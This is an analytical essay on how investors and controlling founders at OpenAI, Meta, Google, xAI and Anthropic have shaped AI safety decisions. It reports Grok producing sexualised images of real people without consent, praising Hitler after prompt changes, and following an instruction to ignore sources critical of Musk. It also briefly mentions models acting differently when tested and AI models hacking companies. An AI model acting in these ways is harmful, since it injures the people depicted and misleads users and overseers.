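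A company's economic waterfall is the rules for who gets paid from its profits, in what order and how much. OpenAI's had limited investors' returns since 2019, when it began running its business through what it called a capped-profit company. Removing a cap can make an investor want more risk. Suppose a stake would be worth 8 if the company moved carefully, and either 30 or nothing, with equal chances, if it moved recklessly. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth 15 on average, so the investor prefers it. With a cap of 10, it is worth only 5 on average, so the investor prefers the careful plan.

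The condition therefore put pressure on OpenAI to pursue profit, and probably to take more risk. SoftBank did not publicly demand less testing, as its announcement contained no terms about testing or releases. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records that it paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, even though the October 2025 restructuring had left the nonprofit in control. The payment brought SoftBank's stake to about 11%.

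Amazon's investment in OpenAI in early 2026 came with a different kind of condition. Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion at first and up to $35 billion later. GeekWire reports that Amazon must pay the rest if OpenAI lists on the stock market or if a milestone not disclosed in the public filing is met. This obligation ends when the companies' collaboration agreement does, or at the end of 2028. In the same set of deals, OpenAI expanded its contract for Amazon's cloud services by $100 billion over eight years, twice the maximum Amazon might invest.

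### Which investors want less safety

The argument that founder control protects safety commitments assumes that investors want less safety than the founder does. This seems most likely to be true of cloud companies that invest in a developer and also sell to it. Amazon would own about 6% of OpenAI after investing the full $50 billion. If a safety pause reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion and cost Amazon $1.5 billion in cloud profits, Amazon's loss as a supplier would be two and a half times its $600 million loss as a shareholder.

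Amazon and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, so either could recover some of that loss if OpenAI's customers moved to Anthropic. They have more to fear from an industry-wide pause than from one developer's, because it would reduce the sales of all their customers at once. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic would slow down only alongside its competitors, the only slowdown it would join is the kind these two investors have more reason to fear.

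Venture funds probably want less safety too, though there is less evidence for this. They depend on a few very large successes to pay for many failures, and they eventually have to return money to their own investors, so a long delay costs them more than it would a pension fund. The 2024 refund right is consistent with this. But venture investors backed OpenAI and Anthropic knowing that both had unusual structures, so some may accept more caution than this suggests.

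Pension funds have asked for more accountability, and some church and union-linked investors have asked for more oversight of AI. But the pension funds' letters to SpaceX were about investors' rights, so they are weak evidence that those funds would give up returns to keep a model off the market.

Index funds have the best financial reason to want restraint because they own shares across the whole market. They also have the greatest need for votes, since they cannot easily sell a company they dislike. Epstein describes concerns that SpaceX's quick entry into stock indexes would force these funds to buy its shares despite its charter. Yet they have so far given AI proposals little support, perhaps partly because fund managers believe they must put each company's share price first.

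Most small shareholders do not vote. Holders of 1,231 million of Alphabet's one-vote shares took no part in its 2026 meeting, and brokers held another 580 million for clients who gave no instructions on the shareholder proposals. Together these are 31% of the company's one-vote shares, and small shareholders probably own most of them. Equal voting would therefore transfer most of the founders' power to fund managers rather than to the public.

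The assumption about investors is therefore largely true of the companies and funds that finance private developers, but mostly unproven for shareholders of listed ones. This is a problem for defenders of supervoting shares, which protect a founder from being outvoted by shareholders but do little against a funder who can withhold money. If SoftBank had made the same offer to a founder with 80% of OpenAI's votes, the founder could have refused the condition but would still have had to find the missing $20 billion elsewhere.

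## How controlling founders have decided at Meta and Google

Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta, is its chief executive, and decides some product rules himself. Page and Brin have voting control of Alphabet but gave up their management posts in 2019. Comparing the two companies helps show how much it matters whether a controlling founder also runs the company.

### Zuckerberg's bet on superintelligence

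In the summer of 2025 Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work around superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. He committed $14.3 billion to a deal with the data company Scale AI that brought in its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort (Fortune, 2025). Meta also offered researchers at rival companies hundreds of millions of dollars and planned to spend tens of billions a year on infrastructure (Fortune, 2025).

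Zuckerberg almost certainly made this decision. He announced the aim in a public letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, in July 2025. On a podcast that September, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow. If Meta did waste $200 billion, the loss would cost him about $26 billion through his roughly 13% stake and other shareholders about $174 billion.

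In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's capital spending was nearly double that of a year earlier, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. This spending and billions of dollars in legal settlements put pressure on profit and cash flow. Meta's shares fell 11% in a day in October 2025 after the company raised its spending plans, but Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) reports that they rose after the latest results.

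Zuckerberg's votes probably mattered more to the metaverse, his earlier project to build virtual worlds. In October 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking Meta to limit its metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Meta's share price fell by about 64% that year. Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs, but the division responsible for the metaverse still lost about $16 billion in 2023. A chief executive without a majority of the votes might well have had to give in to investors.

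On AI, companies whose shares carry equal votes have spent just as heavily. Microsoft, where every share has one vote, put about $35 billion into capital spending between July and September 2025, or 45% of its revenue. Meta spent about $19 billion, or 38%, though the two companies count leases a little differently. Zuckerberg's votes would protect his plan if investors turned against it, but competition might have pushed any chief executive of Meta the same way. Meta's decision to spend this much probably raised risk, because it kept a lagging developer in the race and gave its rivals another reason to hurry.

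### Who gets the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

Zuckerberg used to be the best-known advocate of releasing the weights of AI models. In July 2024 he published an essay defending open release, and Meta released the weights of its largest Llama model. A year later, in his superintelligence letter, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised laboratory, when it launched in April 2026. In August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, and said it would give developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

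There is again good evidence that Zuckerberg was personally involved, because he argued for the policy under his own name each time. Withholding the weights of Meta's strongest models probably lowered the risk of misuse, but it also protects a product Meta can charge for, and it is hard to tell which reason counted more. His voting control may have made little difference, since OpenAI released two open models in August 2025 while keeping its best ones closed, and Microsoft has also published the weights of small models.

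Zuckerberg explained his wider reasoning in a 6,500-word essay in August 2026. It proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety", as quoted in PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. Critics told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was not fully reckoning with the risks. One of them, Anthony Aguirre, head of an AI safety nonprofit, pointed to at least three times when AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies.

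The balance-of-power argument is also awkward for a controlling shareholder to make, because giving small models to the public does not reduce the shareholder's power to decide what happens to the largest one.

### Meta's rules for catastrophic risks

In May 2024, Meta signed a set of international safety commitments that included a promise to publish rules for dangerous models. Under its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, Meta would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" risk level if the company could not reduce the danger.

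The current version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, changes that instruction to "develop with mitigations". Meta may continue developing a critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower. This wording still allows a pause, but Meta no longer explicitly promises to stop.

The revision softens the response to the worst dangers, but other changes make the rules stricter on paper. The first version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The second adds loss of control, where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. It also treats a model as critical if developing it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, even before its release. Meta commits to publishing a safety report with each major release, including any signs that a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

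The chief AI officer approves each release. Wang holds that post (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*) and also leads Meta's attempt to catch up with its rivals. He supervises the director of alignment and risk, who runs the assessments. Employees' reports that Meta has broken the rules go to both of them and to an internal governance team. The board oversees compliance in general terms. Zuckerberg recruited Wang and can replace him, so he does not need a formal role in the process to influence it.

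Meta announced the revised rules in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) on 8 April, the day it launched Muse Spark. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it had evaluated the model extensively under the new framework, but outsiders could not examine the rules before Meta applied them. There is no public evidence that Zuckerberg chose the new wording. Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, published rules of this kind in February 2025.

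The framework covers only catastrophes that nobody could cause without general-purpose AI, and whose effects are immediate or impossible to remedy. It therefore excludes the harm that chatbots do to individual teenagers, where the evidence of Zuckerberg's personal involvement in safety rules is much more detailed.

### Chatbots and minors

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026 his office made public internal messages from early 2024, when Meta was releasing AI companions that could hold romantic conversations. A Reuters report, which LexisNexis reposted as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, describes the messages in detail.

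Several senior people objected to Meta's plans. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

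Zuckerberg's reported position was mixed. According to one message from February 2024, he thought companions should not have explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with underage characters. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present the policy in terms of choice and non-censorship. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of Meta's generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

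Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. The "Mark decision" message is an employee's account of what other managers said he had decided, which is weaker evidence than an order from him. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of cherry-picking. He said the documents clearly showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage romantic characters. That is a fair reading of the February message, but it does not answer the claim about parental controls.

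Zuckerberg's testimony about Instagram gives a clearer idea of how he makes such decisions. In a deposition recorded in 2025 and played to the jury in March 2026, lawyers asked why he had lifted a temporary ban on cosmetic filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. He replied that he cared about not restricting how people express themselves, and had not found the examples convincing as "clear evidence that this was going to be harmful" (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). If the chatbot messages are accurate, he took a similar approach to both products, favouring free expression unless someone could show clear evidence of harm.

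Meta later tightened its chatbot rules under outside pressure. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said it had approved them in error and was changing its policies. In January 2026, shortly before the trial, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions until a new version was ready.

Meta also stopped at least one product because of internal testing. A June 2025 report, which the computer scientist Damon McCoy discussed at the trial, found that an unreleased chatbot failed 66.8% of tests involving child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of those involving suicide and self-harm. *Meta shares truth about troubled AI chatbot* reports that Meta said it had halted the release after seeing such results. The decision shows that Meta's safety staff could prevail, though it is not clear whether Zuckerberg took part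 in it.

Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that Meta argued before the trial that chatbots were outside the scope of the case. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had violated consumer protection law 75,000 times through what it told young users about the risks of its platforms, and imposed a $375 million penalty.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he wrote that Meta had expressed "exasperated surprise" that teenagers did not use its chatbots as instructed, although such misuse was to be expected. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Adults there may not use the chatbots to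 simulate such interactions with a minor. The order lasts five years. The judge refused the state's request for an independent monitor.

The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the total cost at $942 million, including $567 million for a fund to repair the harm. The total is less than a day and a half of revenue at Meta's latest quarterly rate. Meta says it will appeal. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reports that a separate New Mexico case about Facebook privacy left Meta owing $25 billion in October. That is about five weeks of revenue.

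The child-safety judgment is against Meta alone, so the court did not decide whether Zuckerberg was personally responsible. Any chief executive could have refused parental controls. Zuckerberg's voting control made more difference to the people who disagreed with him, because they could not appeal to anyone who could safely overrule him. Even so, giving every share one vote might not have helped, since outside investors gave little support to the 2026 child-safety proposal. Refusing parental controls almost certainly raised the risk to teenagers, who could use the AI companions for about two years.

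### Control from a distance at Google

Page and Brin stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive and president in December 2019. Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, took charge of Alphabet as well. The founders stayed on the board and kept their ten-vote shares.

Page and Brin have kept their voting majority partly because Google created a class of non-voting shares in 2014. Alphabet can use these shares to pay staff and buy companies without diluting the founders' votes. Pichai and his managers run the business, but they know that the founders, acting together, can replace the directors who appointed him.

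### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

The founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, tried for years to limit Google's power over their work. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As conditions of the sale, they asked that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes and that an ethics board oversee how Google used it. Google never published the contract, so outsiders know these terms only from interviews and press reports. Google also never named the members of the ethics board, which reportedly met only once.

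DeepMind's founders then looked for stronger protection. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the talks, reported in May 2021 that the founders had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. They believed that no single company should control the powerful AI they were trying to build. Google ended the talks in April 2021, and Hassabis told the staff.

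DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. The company lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. The founders could resign, but Google would keep the research and the computers. The OpenAI founders who worried in 2017 about a dictatorship under Hassabis may have been worried about the wrong person, since he could not win control even of his own laboratory.

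The reporting does not establish who made the final decision or whether Page or Brin took part. Pichai was running both Google and Alphabet by then. Page and Brin's votes could have helped DeepMind, because controlling shareholders can let go of a valuable subsidiary with much less fear of losing a board election than a hired chief executive at a company where all shares have equal votes. But nobody used the founders' power in this way, and an ordinary company that had spent as much on DeepMind would probably have refused too.

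It is also hard to say whether the refusal made AI more dangerous. An independent DeepMind could have held back models that Google wanted to sell. But it would have needed billions of dollars, and OpenAI's experience suggests that funders would have attached conditions. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merger gave him more influence at Google but made him responsible for Gemini, the model that many Google products depend on.

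### The end of the weapons pledge

In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Pichai published principles under which the company would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

Google removed both promises in February 2025. Hassabis, who had asked for a ban on military use when he sold DeepMind, and Google executive James Manyika wrote the post explaining the new principles. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. Under the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but no longer rules out any particular use.

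The documents show which managers defended this change, but not whether Page and Brin approved it. Microsoft, whose shares carry equal votes, had never made such a pledge, and in 2021 it won a contract worth up to $22 billion to supply headsets to the US Army. OpenAI removed a ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Voting control is therefore unlikely to have caused Google's change.

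The episode counts against the view that founder control protects safety commitments. Page and Brin had the power to insist that Google keep its pledge, but there is no public sign that they tried, despite the promises in their 2004 letter to shareholders. Dropping the pledge raised the risk that Google's AI would contribute to lethal mistakes, although people who think democracies need better weapons would also see a benefit.

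### Brin's return

Page and Brin became more involved after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Pichai had asked for their help, and that they had reviewed Google's plans and approved ideas for adding chatbot features to its search engine. The paper also reported that Google intended to speed up its reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI. By mid-2023, Brin was in the office several days a week, working on Gemini.

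Brin's comments on safety have been mixed. In March 2024, after Gemini generated historically inaccurate pictures of people, he said Google had "definitely messed up", mainly by not testing thoroughly. In a February 2025 memo to Gemini staff, he recommended working 60 hours a week, wrote that the final race to AGI had begun, and complained that Google kept building "nanny products" full of filters, The Verge reported. He wanted the company to trust its users more.

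Brin does not manage the Gemini team, so the memo was advice. But staff may find it hard to ignore advice from someone with about a quarter of Alphabet's votes. The next month Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not publish a safety report on it for about three weeks. There is no evidence that Brin caused the delay. The pressure to hurry was not unique to Google. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, arguing that it was not a frontier model.

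### The same decisions at Microsoft

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its choices give some idea of what Meta and Google might have done without founder control. DeepMind co-founder Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 to lead its consumer AI business, and moved in March 2026 to focus on models and superintelligence.

| Decision | Who made it | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's spending on superintelligence | Zuckerberg | Spent a larger share of its revenue in mid-2025 and set up its own superintelligence team that November |
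| Meta's move to keep its strongest weights private | Zuckerberg | Published the weights of small models |
| Meta's revised rules for catastrophic risks | Not public; Wang approves releases under them | Published its own rules in February 2025 |
| No parental controls on Meta's chatbots in 2024 | Zuckerberg, according to an employee's message | Ruled out erotic chatbots in October 2025 |
| Google's faster AI reviews after ChatGPT | Pichai's management, with advice from Page and Brin | Launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and had to restrict it within days |
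| Google's removal of its weapons pledge | Google's managers | Never made such a pledge |

Microsoft acted much like Meta or Google on spending, model weights, military work and the rush to release chatbots. Competition explains those decisions at least as well as founders' voting control does.

The companies differ most clearly on companion chatbots. Suleyman said that Microsoft would not offer erotica and that other companies would build it. Founder control is not the only possible explanation, since Microsoft sells mainly to businesses and had less to gain from teenage users. But chatbot safety is also where the internal messages most directly link a controlling founder to a specific rule. Zuckerberg could settle a detailed question against the advice of his safety staff because he was involved in product decisions every week. Page and Brin mostly left such questions to managers, who responded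 to competition much as Microsoft's did. That could change without a shareholder vote if Brin, who has written memos, started giving orders.

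## How Musk's control has worked at xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 co-founders, as a company with a legal duty to consider the public. By the time its parent company, SpaceX, listed on the stock market in June 2026, xAI had given up that duty and all 11 co-founders had reportedly left. Musk also runs the business himself, so xAI is probably the clearest case of a frontier developer in which one person makes the decisions.

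### From public benefit corporation to part of SpaceX

Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its effect on society each year and to publish a report. This was a weak check, because members of the public could not sue to enforce it. Still, a yearly report would have required xAI to disclose something about its chatbot, Grok.

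CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped its status as a public benefit corporation by May 2024 without announcing it. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had found the change in Nevada's records. xAI had never published an impact report. Musk's lawyer seems not to have known about the change, since he still called xAI a public benefit corporation in a May 2025 filing in the lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission.

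In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network where Grok answers users in public. Musk already controlled both companies. Before the deal, X could in theory have refused to carry a chatbot that embarrassed it, but afterward the same company owned both X and Grok.

SpaceX, which Musk also controlled, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, while regulators in several countries were investigating Grok's sexualised images. The Next Web put xAI's value at about $250 billion and SpaceX's at $1 trillion. An xAI investor who was unhappy about Grok now owned shares in a company whose business was mostly rockets and satellites, and so had less reason to object.

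The June listing added one outside check, because securities law requires a public company to disclose its risks. SpaceX warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could produce "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" and lead to lawsuits. It had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about such images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026). As a private company, xAI did not have to tell the public any of this. But SpaceX's charter and bylaws give shareholders very little power to act on the information.

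### What SpaceX's shareholders can do

Only holders of a majority of the Class B supervoting shares can remove Musk as a director, chief executive or chairman, and he owns nearly all of those shares. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard scholar who studies controlling shareholders with small equity stakes, told Reuters in April 2026 that the provision "is not common". He said that boards usually keep the power to dismiss a chief executive, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board.

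SpaceX's removal rule mainly deprives its directors of a short period of authority, perhaps a few days. Under the usual rule, they could dismiss Musk in an evening, and he would have to replace them to get his job back. He could do that quickly, because Class B holders can act in writing without a meeting or notice. But a few days might be enough to switch off a dangerous model, and a public dismissal would also alert regulators and staff.

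As a controlled company, SpaceX is exempt from requirements to have independent directors on its board and on the committees that nominate directors and set executives' pay. This exemption probably matters less than the removal rule, since Musk could replace independent directors too.

**Going to court.** SpaceX's bylaws send nearly all shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, a state court that opened in 2024. Disputes that cannot go there go to arbitration, a private hearing before paid arbitrators (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). These include some of the most important cases. The law professor Mohsen Manesh points out in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that only federal courts can hear claims under the main American law against securities fraud. The Business Court therefore has to turn those claims away, and they go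 to arbitration.

The bylaws also bar shareholders from suing as a group. Suppose SpaceX told investors that Grok's safeguards worked when managers knew they did not, and a million shareholders each lost $5,000 when the truth came out. Their combined claim would be worth $5 billion, but a shareholder who had to sue alone would probably spend more than $5,000 on lawyers. Manesh thinks the ban has a stronger legal basis in arbitration than in the Business Court, and expects the courts to decide whether SpaceX can impose it.

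A shareholder who believes the directors have harmed SpaceX needs 3% of its shares to sue on the company's behalf. That stake would be worth about $52.5 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking before the listing. Texas law also protects directors unless they committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law, or acted beyond the company's powers, as Ervine (2026) notes in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*. Directors who carelessly approved a badly tested model would therefore be protected. Delaware companies can also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so the 3% requirement is probably the bigger obstacle.

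SpaceX's filing is inconsistent about how much stock a shareholder needs to put a proposal to a vote. One passage requires 3% of the voting shares, while another also allows a holding worth $1 million, which many funds could meet. Either way, the shareholder must have held the stock for six months and must ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so nobody can meet the 67% requirement without asking him.

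These rules apply only to shareholders. State attorneys general, former employees and people harmed by Grok can still sue as usual, and they have brought most of the known cases about its safety.

### Grok's political posts

On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering questions about unrelated subjects, such as baseball, with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who grew up there, had often made similar claims. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions given to it before each conversation, at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The company promised to publish the prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

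No public evidence shows that Musk ordered the change, and xAI did not name the person responsible. In February xAI had also blamed an employee when users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. If both explanations are true, individual employees had twice changed what Grok told the public without anyone checking. Such a management failure could happen at any company, but both changes favoured Musk or his opinions.

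Musk's part in the events of July 2025 is better documented. In June he complained publicly that one of Grok's answers about political violence was "objectively false" and that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and said he was working on it. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. Its published prompt soon included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

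xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. On 12 July it apologised and blamed a code update, live for 16 hours, that had added old instructions to the prompt. Those instructions had told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after it insulted President Erdoğan.

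Musk had publicly demanded a change in Grok's politics, but nobody has shown that he wrote or approved the instructions that xAI blamed. The New York Times found a more direct example of his influence. On 10 July, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok named low birth rates, a frequent concern of Musk's, as the biggest threat.

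Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025 and now runs an AI safety think tank, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's report, adds that Kim says he complained repeatedly that safety was not a priority. He feared that Grok might encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. No court has yet tested these claims against xAI's records.

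### The sexualised images

xAI gave all Grok users tools to create and edit images in December 2025, according to Virginia's lawsuit. Within days, people on X were replying to photographs of women, and sometimes children, with requests for Grok to undress them. One group of researchers estimated that it produced about 3 million sexualised images, as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters in April 2026.

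On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January, about two weeks after the complaints began, it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The block didn't fully work. When Reuters reporters later tested Grok with 55 requests for sexualised images of people, it complied with 45, even though the reporters often said the person had not consented.

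During these weeks, Musk shared jokes about Grok's bikini pictures but also warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. That denial did not cover most of the complaints, which were about images of people in underwear or bikinis.

The evidence that Musk had resisted safeguards comes from anonymous sources. CNN reported in January that he had long objected to what he saw as excessive censorship in Grok, and had told staff at a meeting that he was unhappy about restrictions on its image generator. A former employee told The Verge in February that Musk was actively trying to make the model "more unhinged". These accounts agree with one another and with his public remarks, so they are fairly believable. But neither outlet reported an order from Musk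 to remove a particular safeguard.

The company says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. In a statement quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), SpaceX's AI unit, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, called sexual content involving minors abhorrent and said it would help the authorities pursue people who tried to make it. SpaceX also released Grok 4.7 in September with safety upgrades, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

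Governments reacted faster than any investor. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, and Britain, California and the European Commission opened investigations in January. French prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning in April on matters including complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, but he did not appear, The Jerusalem Post reported.

On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies. Virginia's attorney general alleged that they had removed standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product. On 1 December New Mexico also sued, naming Musk himself as a defendant. Its attorney general says the companies ignored years of warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). The state says the warnings came from employees, testers and users, but its announcement does not give their dates,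 as Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out. The dates matter because a warning in November 2025 would mean that xAI launched the tools knowing the danger, while one in January would mean only that it was slow to react.

Suing Musk personally also changes who pays. If SpaceX lost the $500 million it set aside, Musk would bear about $200 million of the loss through his 40% stake, and other shareholders would bear the rest. He would have to pay all of a penalty against himself, unless SpaceX agreed to cover it.

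### xAI's safety rules and the people who left

In May 2024 xAI signed the same international safety commitments as Meta. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but missed that deadline and published the final version in August. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts, without a safety report, which it also published in August.

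The framework covered loss of control and help with weapons and cyberattacks. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests in certain tests. xAI also said a model should lie less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie. A specific number is better than a vague promise because outsiders can check it, but this limit is remarkably lenient. Like Meta's framework, xAI's was about catastrophes, so it did little to prevent the harm Grok actually did.

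xAI also had few people to apply such rules. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that its safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. According to CNN, three employees who had worked on safety, including the head of product safety, left around the time of the image scandal. CNN did not establish why.

The co-founders' departures are weaker evidence about safety. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, and praised Musk. Greg Yang cited illness. Several others left in early 2026 during a reorganisation, and Musk said in March that xAI "was not built right" the first time and needed rebuilding. TechCrunch reported later that month that the last co-founder had left. Whatever their reasons, xAI lost the people with the best standing to disagree with Musk, as co-founders at OpenAI did in 2017 when they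 refused to give him control.

### Why Musk says he needs control

Musk says he wants control because he fears losing dangerous technology to someone else. On a call with Tesla's investors in October 2025, he asked whether, if he built an "enormous robot army", he could "just be ousted at some point in the future". He said he did not feel comfortable building the robots without a strong influence over them.

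This argument is more serious than the phrase "robot army" suggests. If a company builds machines that could do great harm, someone will control them, and Tesla's shareholders could give that control to a person with worse judgment than Musk's. Musk has also supported limits on himself. In August 2024 he backed a California bill that would have required safety testing of the largest AI models. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

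Musk sought much less voting power at Tesla than he has at SpaceX. He wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes and threatened to build AI and robots elsewhere if he did not get them, according to Gould and Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk*. He described that share as "not so much that I could control the company, even if I go bonkers". That is a sensible limit, but his power at SpaceX exceeds it, because he would keep control there even if his judgment failed.

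Supporters of SpaceX's structure argue that reaching Mars will take decades, and that a board able to dismiss Musk after one bad year might abandon the attempt, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. This argument is reasonable for rockets but much less persuasive for a chatbot, because the worst chatbot failures at xAI developed within hours or weeks.

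One person's authority should at least make such failures quicker to correct. Musk got Grok's answer about Western civilisation changed overnight, so he could have had the image tools switched off just as fast. The July 2025 code update was live for only 16 hours, but there is no evidence that Musk's involvement shortened that time. Microsoft, which had no controlling founder, took about as long in 2016 to shut down Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users had provoked into racist posts.

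### What an ordinary board could have done

Directors do not watch a chatbot hour by hour, so no board could have stopped the Hitler posts as they appeared. A board's best chance to act came in the five months between those posts, in July 2025, and December, when the image tools reached all users. Grok had already embarrassed xAI in February and May. Independent directors could have ordered an outside review, hired more safety staff, let them report directly to the board, and required someone other than Musk to approve new image features. In February 2026, SpaceX's directors could have refused to buy xAI until it had fixed Grok.

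Directors might not have done any of this. xAI was behind its rivals and needed users, and a hired chief executive would have felt the same pressure. OpenAI, which has no controlling founder, announced in October 2025 that it would allow erotica for adults.

However, when the Reuters reporters gave similar requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused, which suggests that competition did not force xAI to let Grok undress real people. An ordinary board would probably have insisted on the same safeguard, if only to avoid being the one company without it. But Meta and Google also have controlling founders, and their models refused too. Musk's voting control explains why nobody at xAI could overrule him, but his dislike of restrictions seems to better explain why Grok had so few.

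## How Anthropic divides power between its founders and a trust

Anthropic's founders have accepted more limits on their control than Musk or Zuckerberg. The company's prospectus, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, gives the seven co-founders a majority of general shareholder votes and calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." But a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. This is the clearest attempt so far to use founders' votes to protect a safety mission. How well it works depends on what happens when the founders and the trust disagree.

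### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, describes five classes of stock. Only Class A and Class N carry a claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
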